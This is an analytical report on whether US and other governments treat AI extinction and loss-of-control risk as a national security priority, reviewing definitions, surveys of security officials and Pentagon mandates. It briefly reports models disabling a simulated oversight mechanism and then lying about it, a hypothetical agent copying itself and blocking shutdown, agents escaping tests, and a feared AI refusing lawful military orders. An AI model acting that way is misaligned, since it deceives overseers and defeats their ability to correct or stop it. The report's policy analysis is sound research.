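# AI extinction risk as a national security priority, and what leaders' summits show about government attention to frontier AI

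## What would count as making AI extinction risk a security priority?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI systems kill every human being. Researchers have argued about it for decades, and in 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly ranked it alongside nuclear war. Governments already have a national security establishment to assess and respond to threats of that size, made up of ministries, armed forces, intelligence agencies and the bodies that advise them. Whether it has taken up AI extinction risk is a factual question, but it is hard to answer because a minister can name a danger in a speech and do nothing else about it for years. Answering it requires some agreement on which observable signs would show that the risk is a priority.

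### Frontier AI, catastrophe and control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, so legislators who need a fixed threshold have based it on computing power. Under California's 2025 frontier AI law, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model counts as "frontier" if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. The companies that build such models are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

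"Catastrophic" is less precise. In the U.S. Code, Congress defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events grave enough to harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. California's legislators set the bar for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The same adjective thus covers events that could differ in size by a factor of a million, and an official who warns of catastrophic AI risk may mean a single incident in one city. CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, complained that public debate uses "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposed sorting crises by how far a state can respond to them. In this report, a catastrophic risk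 is the chance of harm on a very large scale that need not end humanity.

The dangers can be sorted by cause as well as by severity, and the main division by cause is between misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a model does what its user wants, and the user intends harm. For example, a terrorist group might ask a model how to make a virus spread more easily, then follow the instructions. In a loss of control, AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its servers, and the agent, pursuing a goal that nobody intended, copies itself to computers elsewhere and blocks the command that would shut it down. Researchers have produced small versions of this in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled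 a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

The boundary is blurry, since a person could also instruct an AI system to escape control. Official definitions also disagree on how severe a loss of control must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so a fairly modest failure could qualify. Even a permanent loss of control need not kill everyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for outcomes short of catastrophe, though it predicts that most of them would be bad and all of them would last. So a government can worry about loss of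 control without worrying about extinction, and sufficiently lethal misuse could in principle end humanity without any loss of control.

*Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists study, gives security analysts' standard formula as risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, paid for the study. A threat is an actor with intentions and capabilities, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat through, and the consequence is the resulting harm. Because the terms multiply, an analyst who sees no threat actor will put the risk near zero, however large the consequence. Misuse fits the formula easily, but loss of control strains it because a weakness in human oversight produces the hostile actor, so the threat and the vulnerability are not separate.

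### How AI could kill everyone

Killing all humans is much harder than killing most of them. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether AI could cause human extinction, and described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tested it against three dangers, assuming that the AI was trying to kill everyone.

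The nuclear case supported the hypothesis. Even if an AI system fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team expected survivors, because people are too numerous and too scattered. The case of pathogens supported it less well. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably approach total lethality, though the AI would still have to reach the communities that sealed themselves off. Ordinary climate change would also fall short of extinction, but a few hundred megatons of far stronger greenhouse gases, which industry already knows how to make, would be enough to cause it.

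For any of these, an AI system would need an objective that included extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to win human help and hide its purpose, and the means to keep going after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer considers that combination immensely difficult but plausible, and thinks developers might even create it unintentionally. His method has an obvious gap because it covers only dangers people already understand. Those most worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all fields, expect it to find routes to extinction that no team of three could list in advance. Security analysts find the subject uncomfortable partly because that objection is hard to test.

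Bengio and colleagues say an AI system could escape human control if it had sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave it access and opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but at levels too low to cause loss of control. They also reported that the length of task AI agents could complete alone had been doubling about every seven months, so such judgements quickly become outdated. Some experts regard extinction as plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

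### How the idea reached governments

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the worry about extinction from AI in the early decades of computing, and Turing cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* when he did. The worry entered American law in December 2022, when Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act's examples of catastrophic and existential threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) lists six areas that Congress wanted the resulting assessment to cover, including the use and development of AI.

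Public attention came five months later, on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. It called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

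The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is deliberately short. According to its preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct text might help. It did help, and governments repeated the concern at Bletchley Park in November 2023. But the statement, kept short enough for the heads of rival companies to sign together, leaves out what a government should do. Its most useful part is the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, because states have long records of dealing with both, and those records show what treating a risk as a priority requires.

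### A scale of priority

A government can take a danger more or less seriously, and greater commitment is usually more expensive. Five steps cover most of the range. Accidents at nuclear power stations are a useful example because the United States has taken all five steps to address them.

1. **Officials mention the risk.** It turns up in a speech, a strategy or a joint declaration. American politicians talked about reactor safety from the beginning of civil nuclear power, and talking cost them little.
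2. **Analysts assess it in official threat documents.** They estimate how it could happen, how likely it is and how it compares with other dangers. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put numbers on the odds of a meltdown and on the deaths that would follow.
3. **A named body becomes responsible.** Somebody now has to answer for failure. For American reactors that has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 1975.
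4. **Money and staff follow.** The Commission pays resident inspectors to work at the plants themselves.
5. **The government binds someone, or gives up something it values.** No company may run a reactor without a licence, and the Commission can order a plant to shut down, at the price of the electricity.

Nuclear weapons illustrate the harder form of the last step, in which a state restrains itself. Washington and Moscow accepted limits on their own strategic arsenals, which both valued highly. They have since let those limits lapse. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the last agreement has expired, leaving no treaty cap on those weapons for the first time since 1972. A government can reverse step five while its warning centres and nuclear staffs keep working as before.

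A step can also be only partly taken. The 2022 Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, with a report to Congress within a year and another every ten years, an interval better suited to supervolcanoes than to AI. The Act clearly meets step two. It only partly meets step three, because it names the officials but requires them to describe the danger, not to reduce it. The choice of officials is also telling, because Congress gave the lead to the homeland security department and its disaster agency, and listed the national security adviser, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff only among those to consult. The Director of National Intelligence is not on that list, although the two coordinators may add others.

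California went straight to step five, at least for catastrophes as its law defines them. The law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers both misuse and loss of control, since it lists a model giving expert help with weapons separately from a model evading its developer's control. But California is not a national security establishment, and the law exempts lawful federal government activity.

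A government may spend heavily on AI security to stay ahead of a rival or to protect valuable models from theft. Such spending is weak evidence that the government prioritises extinction risk, even if the spending happens to reduce that risk. The scale also does not count officials' private beliefs. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* that dozens of current and former US officials see at least a 10% chance that humans lose control of AI, but an agency can employ many worried people and have no programme to address the risk.

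The scale measures what governments have done, not whether they were right, so a low place on it does not prove negligence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave society exposed. A government that finds the danger far-fetched could reasonably stop at assessment.

### What summits and public papers can show

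International summits are the most visible sign of government attention to AI, and most of what they show belongs to step one. The host picks the subject, as when Britain held the AI Safety Summit in 2023 and India held the AI Impact Summit in 2026. The forewords to the *International AI Safety Report* follow the same pattern, with a British minister writing about security and his country's AI Security Institute, and an Indian minister tying safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power. If there is less talk of extinction at one summit than at the one before, the change of host may explain it.

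Declarations have a different weakness, which is that everyone present has to be willing to sign. The text therefore drifts toward what the most reluctant government will accept, and a very worried government can sign the same text as an indifferent one. Taking part also commits a country to little. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, and those experts gave technical feedback without endorsing any policy. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, though this alone doesn't show that the Chinese government cares more.

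A summit is still good evidence of what leaders are prepared to say in front of one another and which subjects they refuse to discuss. Summits occasionally produce something that outlasts the meeting, such as a shared scientific assessment or a new institute, which counts at steps two and three. A binding agreement would count at step five.

Much of the rest is not public. Intelligence agencies do not publish their classified assessments, and a war game about runaway AI might leave no public record. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers often do not disclose the safety problems they know arose during development. Even mandatory reporting may not help outsiders, since California exempts its incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries.

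Governments can keep less secret about AI, however, than they could about the bomb. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* contrasts nuclear weapons, which began inside government, with AI, where private firms play a much larger part. A state can hide a study or a small research team, but it can hardly hide a general rule that private companies have to obey. The absence of any such rule is therefore better evidence that a state has not made the risk a priority than the absence of a published threat assessment. The same briefing suggests asking anyone with a view on AI risk what evidence would change their mind. That question has fairly concrete answers for the inferences people commonly draw about governments.

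| What an observer sees | Tempting inference | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders speak of extinction or loss of control at a summit | Their governments give the danger priority | No assessment, responsible office or budget follows |
| A summit declaration leaves the danger out | Governments have dropped it | Their testing bodies keep their staff and their remit |
| Public threat assessments do not mention it | Intelligence agencies dismiss it | Testimony, budget requests or declassified papers reveal work on it |
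| A government spends heavily on AI security | It is paying to prevent loss of control | Budget papers tie the money to rivals, hackers or weapons |
| A government binds frontier developers | It is acting against extinction risk | The legal threshold is far lower, or legislators gave other reasons |
| A government binds nobody | It does not take the danger seriously | Companies accepted equivalent limits in private, and officials can enforce them |

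## What do national security professionals say about the risk?

Officials' private beliefs do not raise a government's place on the scale of priority, but they help to explain it. Defence departments and intelligence agencies may do little about loss of control because their staff think it is a fantasy. If many of the staff are worried and these bodies still do little, the cause must be something else, perhaps money, politics or the way they work.

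Until recently, researchers had almost no evidence on this question. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identified only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI. In that survey, Horowitz and Khan asked 690 local officials about technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. Local officials do not write threat assessments, but on 2 September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit think tank, published what it believes is the first survey of people who do.

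### Who answered

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people with experience in fields such as defence, diplomacy, intelligence and cybersecurity. The team sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to everyone who finished. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions and was open from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Sixteen people answered in an interview and the rest online. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies expert predictions, advised on the questions, and two of the report's four authors work there. The Future of Life Institute funded the project.

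About 87% of the respondents worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Among those with government experience, 47% had served in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff. Only 21%, or about 20 people, had worked in an intelligence agency.

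IST asked respondents how likely an AI catastrophe was and how much risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. It based this pair of questions on the problem the physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942, when he had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to carry on.

### Misuse came first

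Respondents picked what they considered the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Misuse by adversaries, for example with AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, was chosen by 72%, and automated disinformation by 51%. The vulnerability of AI systems to cyberattack and humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems tied for third place at 39% each.

The last of these is the closest the ranking came to loss of control, but it is still quite different from an AI agent escaping its operators. Ceding agency is a slow process in which people hand over more and more decisions and stop checking the results. One respondent worried about not knowing what people had already outsourced to AI, or which human skills had declined as a result. A separate question about military uses produced a similar answer. The top concern, which 62% put in their top three, was AI speeding up operations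 until human commanders could not keep pace, which could happen even if the AI worked as designed.

A top-three ranking shows only what people worry about most. Someone who thinks loss of control is quite likely may still leave it out in favour of a threat that has already arrived. Everyone also saw the options in the same order, which may have led more people to pick those near the top.

### How likely, and how bad

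The questions about probability give a different impression from the ranking.

| Event | Time frame | What respondents answered |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median probability of 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people | Before 2050 | 40% of respondents put the chance at 5% or more, and 26% put it at 10% or more |
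| AI causes human extinction | Within 50 years | A majority put the chance below 1% |

People have already misread the first row. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reported that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years with no way to regain it. In the full report, 33% is the median probability, so about half the respondents put the chance at one in three or lower. Lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but a typical answer of one in three does not show confidence. It is still a high figure for an event that people could not reverse, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, the result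 in DiMolfetta's headline.

The same group thought mass death much less likely. If a respondent gave loss of control a 33% chance and a catastrophe a 4% chance, and every catastrophe came from loss of control, only about one loss of control in eight would kill 10 million people. The actual share would be lower, because misuse would cause some of the catastrophes and the catastrophe question covered a much longer period. Many respondents must therefore have been picturing a loss of control that most people survive, which fits their worry about slowly ceding agency.

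They also expected powerful AI soon. The questionnaire defined AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess for its arrival was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median forecast for the move to superintelligence was 2038, though 20 people said it would never happen. Several respondents rejected both concepts, and some suspected companies of bending the definitions to attract investment. Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

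A 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people amounts to 500,000 expected deaths, or roughly 20,000 a year between now and 2050. That is a minimum, because the question set no upper limit on the death toll. Security agencies put great effort into preventing attacks that would kill far fewer people. However, the calculation depends on the 5% estimate, which nobody can check against a record of past AI catastrophes.

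In the most widely quoted result, 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of AI leadership. This is consistent with the 60% who did not put the risk at 5% or more, because respondents chose their own limits and many chose very low ones. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%. Someone who sees a 2% chance of catastrophe but would accept less than 1% counts towards the 61%, even though their estimate is well below 5%.

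The percentages also come from different groups. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions, and 24% of respondents said they were too uncertain to name a limit. Of the 56, about 25 put the risk above their limit, nine put the two in the same range, and 22 put the risk below. The 61% combines the first two groups, which total 34 people, fewer than a third of the 111. The nine people's answers are ambiguous, since someone who chose "1% to under 5%" for both might have been thinking of a 2% risk and a 4% limit. In the foreword, IST's chief executive Philip Reiner and the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan overstate the result by describing it as the view of a majority of respondents.

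Exceeding the limit did not lead most respondents to favour a slowdown either. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Only 12% wanted to prioritise safety strongly. That figure should be much higher if people applied their stated limits literally. Some may have answered the question about limits as a matter of principle and the question about speed with China in mind. A majority (54%) expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the two countries.

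These answers don't measure belief in extinction. Ten million deaths would be about one person in 800. Covid-19 probably killed more people than that, counting unrecorded deaths, and the world's population grew throughout. Respondents gave lower odds for extinction itself, even over a longer period. An answer below 1% might come from someone who finds the idea absurd, or from someone who puts the odds at one in 200. Those opinions are very different, because a one in 200 chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 40 million expected deaths, 80 times as many as a 5% chance of losing ten million. So most respondents could rank extinction as the least likely of the three events and still have reason, based on expected deaths, to treat it as the most serious.

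### What the specialists added

Respondents could also answer questions in their own fields. Only the 42 who took the cybersecurity section were asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had gone beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group (48%) said it depended entirely on how the system was built. In their summary of key findings, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues attribute this result to respondents in general and leave out the 28%. On ordinary hacking, the panel expected AI to help defenders a great deal, but 57% thought it would favour attackers first.

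Another 42 people, mostly experts in defence and in nuclear or related weapons, answered the nuclear section. Half of them found the use of AI in nuclear command and control concerning, and 21% viewed it positively. They mostly feared accidents. Among their top three dangers, 62% included mistaken recommendations from AI, and the same share included people trusting a machine too readily under time pressure. Such accidents could cause enormous loss of life even if no AI system had goals of its own.

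The chemical and biological section had only 25 respondents, so each person accounted for four percentage points. Some 70% thought AI already made biological weapons easier to develop or would do so within about three years, and 52% thought it helped attackers more than defenders. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the launch event that she was surprised by how much the respondents agreed. According to Mauro, she hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. The panel disagreed about how much the ability to design a pathogen matters, since an attacker must still grow, store and spread it.

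### Weak points in the evidence

These respondents are not typical security officials. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they probably reached too many people who already see AI as an important issue. In the foreword, Reiner and Shanahan suggest that the sample size guards against bias, but a larger sample drawn from the same networks would have the same slant. In the extreme case, if all 239 invitees who did not finish the survey had put the chance of loss of control below 10%, the 87% would fall to about 28%. The true figure is surely higher, though nobody can say by how much.

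Familiarity with AI could also make people better judges of the risk. An arms control negotiator who has used an AI agent may judge loss of control at least as well as one who hasn't. The survey is good evidence that experienced Americans close to AI policy take loss of control seriously, but much weaker evidence about the tank commanders, signals analysts and budget officers who make up most of a national security establishment.

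The survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, describes its work as reducing extreme risks from transformative technologies. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. That same month, it and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced the survey. *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) lists a catastrophic loss of control among the subjects the project would examine, so the topic was included before respondents were asked what worried them. When the results appeared, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute called them a wake-up call for policymakers.

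Such a sponsor could influence which questions get asked and which answers reach the press release. The answers themselves show less sign of influence. A sponsor trying to prove that security officials fear extinction would not have wanted a majority to answer below 1%, or misuse to top the ranking by so much. The slant is clearer in how people have presented the findings, such as the claim that respondents were "very confident" about loss of control. The full report includes the methods and the awkward results, so it is more reliable than the summaries.

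All the respondents were based in the United States, so the results do not represent opinion in other countries, such as Britain or China. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not separate serving officials from former ones. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said at the launch that many respondents were still in government, and that her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach. The distinction matters because only serving officials can commission an assessment or change a budget, though they may say things in a confidential survey that they would never say in a meeting. IST notes that the support for mandatory regulation in its anonymous answers has not led to broad public calls for it.

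The figures would probably have been higher if the survey had run later. It closed on 15 July, just before a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their tests, and Tkeshelashvili is sure that these would have affected the answers. Some respondents said their forecasts had shifted in the preceding months.

Their written comments may be better evidence of government priorities than the percentages. Respondents widely agreed that no framework, threshold or process exists for turning a warning sign of lost control into a decision. They also complained that the government relies on industry for expertise it lacks. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Respondents were describing their own workplaces, which they know far better than the odds of catastrophe in 2049, and outsiders can check their claims against the public record. *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and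 Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* (Verman and Karlen, October 2026) describes a follow-up meeting at which people from all three groups examined the results and discussed what to do next.

### Other surveys of officials and legislators

No other recent survey asks security officials the same questions, but several are similar. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, covers foreign policy experts' expectations for 2035. Like the IST respondents, these experts had a low opinion of government readiness. Only 5% thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI, and more than 70% named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. Their leading concerns included disruption to jobs, the erosion of democracy and companies gaining power over their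 regulators.

Strategists who work on a wider range of issues worry more about war. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, surveyed 447 of them from 72 countries in late 2025 (*Global Foresight 2036*), and 40% expected another world war within ten years (*Welcome to 2036*, 2026). In the previous year's edition, *Global Foresight 2025*, 58% expected AI to be good for global affairs on balance. The contrast with the IST results suggests that survey results depend heavily on who is invited to respond.

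Evidence about legislators is thinner. *What Washington says about AGI*, a January 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, used one AI model to search for every member of Congress's public statements on AI and another to score them. Few members had said anything that took AGI seriously. The narrated version from LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) adds that the search found no substantial quotations from 151 members, and that both parties were fixated on China. The author warns that the method is subjective and noisy, and a politician who has said nothing in public may still be worried. Congressional aides have answered a proper survey, but on a different matter, with 57% wanting a mixture of federal and state AI rules (Institute for Family Studies, *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid*, 2026).

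Members of Congress have voiced deeper fears in person. The Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a subcommittee roundtable in April that "took a turn toward the existential". The worries it records varied. One member asked about pornographic images of real people, and another feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. The second fear concerns human control of AI, although the system would be preventing deaths.

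In *ControlAI's 2025 impact report*, founder Andrea Miotti (2026) says the campaign group has collected signatures from more than 110 UK lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. They include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. Unlike an anonymous answer, a signature is a public commitment. But the total does not show how many declined to sign, and Miotti says most lawmakers have still not heard of the problem.

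More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, a stronger position than the mild preference for safety among IST's respondents. The American public is even more pessimistic about extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

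## What have American defence and intelligence bodies done about it?

The US government paid for a study of AI extinction risk well before anyone surveyed its security officials. In late 2022 the State Department's nonproliferation bureau hired Gladstone AI, a small American consultancy, for about $250,000. The firm's three authors spoke to more than 200 officials, experts and employees of frontier developers. In March 2024 they warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species", through either weaponisation or loss of control. They recommended measures at step five of the scale of priority. Congress would ban training any model with more than a set amount of computing power, and a new agency would license the most capable models below that limit. Anyone who published the weights of a powerful model, the numbers needed to run a copy of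 it, might go to prison. The report carried a notice that it did not reflect the government's views, and neither Congress nor the White House adopted the limit or created the agency. The State Department had commissioned an assessment, which is step two, without endorsing its findings.

President Biden took a more modest approach in October 2024, when he signed National Security Memorandum 25. It directed the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether it could carry out malicious behaviour on its own, so loss of control had a small place in the plan. This was step three because a named body had the job, although it could neither require companies to take part nor block a release. On 5 June 2026 President Trump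 rescinded the memorandum and signed a replacement, NSPM-11, which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

In December 2025, between the two memoranda, Congress used the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), to order the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up a committee on advanced AI.

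Its members are senior enough that, if they agreed loss of control was a serious danger, they could change what the armed forces buy and how they train. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chairs it together with the deputy defence secretary. The second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force have seats, as do the under secretaries responsible for weapons buying, research, intelligence and the budget, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who runs the Pentagon's central AI office. But every member comes from the Defense Department, so the CIA, the Director of National Intelligence and the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, have no seats.

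The committee has six duties. It must write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or reach AGI, and forecast which technologies could lead to AGI. It must assess how adversaries may use AI and whether they are pursuing AGI. It must also study how advanced AI would affect military commanders, write a strategy for adopting and overseeing it, and analyse the threat from adversaries who use it.

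The section does not mention extinction and addresses loss of control only indirectly. The adoption strategy must consider whether humans can override AI, and must include guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making", though only "to the extent practical". The duty to analyse threats is narrower, because it covers only what adversaries do with AI. A committee could fulfil it without asking what an American system might do if its operators lost control of it. This is because Congress wrote the duty around a hostile actor, as in the standard risk formula, and loss of control does not start with one.

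Congress also left AGI undefined, though it defined "innovation ecosystem". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition instead. The committee can therefore choose a definition that makes AGI look near or remote, and its sense of urgency may depend on that choice.

It is unclear whether the committee exists. *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met. The lack of public evidence proves little, because Congress did not require the Pentagon to announce either event. In March Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days, and suggested that it look at competition with China.

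The committee would have had little time even if it had been on schedule. The law requires it to meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, so it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. It has no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues expect its busy members to be tempted to send subordinates, who could write an adequate report while leaving the hard disagreements for later. They also note that similar committees have pushed the Pentagon to act on software and autonomous systems, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the two chairs care about the work.

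The Pentagon has had a similar body, the Responsible AI Working Council, since 2021 to coordinate its work on safe and trustworthy AI. Government Accountability Office auditors found that the council had not met from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of their report. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. Four parts of the department told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The council still had no charter when the auditors reported in October 2026.

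The steering committee nominally meets step three, and its report would meet step two. Congress gave outsiders one good way to check on the committee by requiring the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of the report. The law does not require the report to discuss loss of control as a danger in its own right, so a report that covers only China and adoption would still comply.

### Model assessment

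Another part of the same act deals with AI that the Pentagon already uses. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) created a team under the Chief Digital and AI Officer to write a standard method for assessing models. The method must cover performance, documentation, testing, security and ethical principles. The list does not mention systems that resist shutdown or deceive their operators, though the team may add other elements. Part of its stated purpose is to help the department develop or buy models quickly.

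The department must then assess every "major" AI system, meaning one that has at least 500 users a year and whose failure or compromise could do serious harm. Systems used only for research or testing are exempt. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may have very few users, so the definition could leave out the highest-stakes cases. The testing exemption is also awkward because the AI agents that escaped in the incidents of summer 2026 were being tested at the time. Those agents belonged to companies, but a military laboratory could have the same accident.

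Congress and the White House gave the Pentagon very different amounts of time for different tasks, as the deadlines show.

| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Set up the AI Futures Steering Committee | Congress |
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the model assessment team | Congress |
| Early September 2026 | Update its rules on autonomous weapons | President |
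| Early October 2026 | Change its buying procedures to take on the most advanced models rapidly | President |
| 31 January 2027 | Report to Congress on AGI | Congress |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the standard method for assessing models | Congress |
| 31 December 2027 | Let the steering committee's mandate end | Congress |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems | Congress |

The steering committee thus expires the day before the first full round of assessments is due, and about four years before 2032, the median date for AGI in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey. Congress would have to act to extend the committee, though it often renews such mandates in a later defence bill.

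### Speed as policy

NSPM-11 set the early October deadline by giving the Defense Secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement. The Pentagon therefore had to be ready to buy new models quickly about eight months before it had to finish its standard method for judging them. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how officials will coordinate the two efforts. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memorandum as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first.

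The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has 15 addressees, including the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The Commerce Secretary is not among them, although the 2024 memorandum had assigned the testing of frontier models to the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. Fudan University notes that three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed a separate executive order setting up a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models' cyber capabilities. The 2024 memorandum listed a broader range of subjects. Officials may still test for other dangers, but the two documents treat adopting AI as a task for the whole security establishment while leaving testing subject to companies' agreement.

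Hegseth had set the same direction in January 2026, when he issued the Pentagon's AI strategy. He wrote that "speed wins", and that moving too slowly was a greater risk for the department than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend, and most researchers think a loss of control would begin with a failure of alignment. Hegseth may have used the word more loosely. He was writing about deploying existing models, and an imperfectly aligned one might do no worse than give a commander bad advice. If he meant what researchers mean, though, the head of the department was being unusually frank in ranking the technical problem behind loss of control below delay.

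That position is hard to place on the scale of priority. Officials may do nothing about a danger because they have never heard of it or because they have weighed it and accepted it, but only the second is a decision that others can argue with. Hegseth published no estimate of either risk, so it is hard to know what would change his mind.

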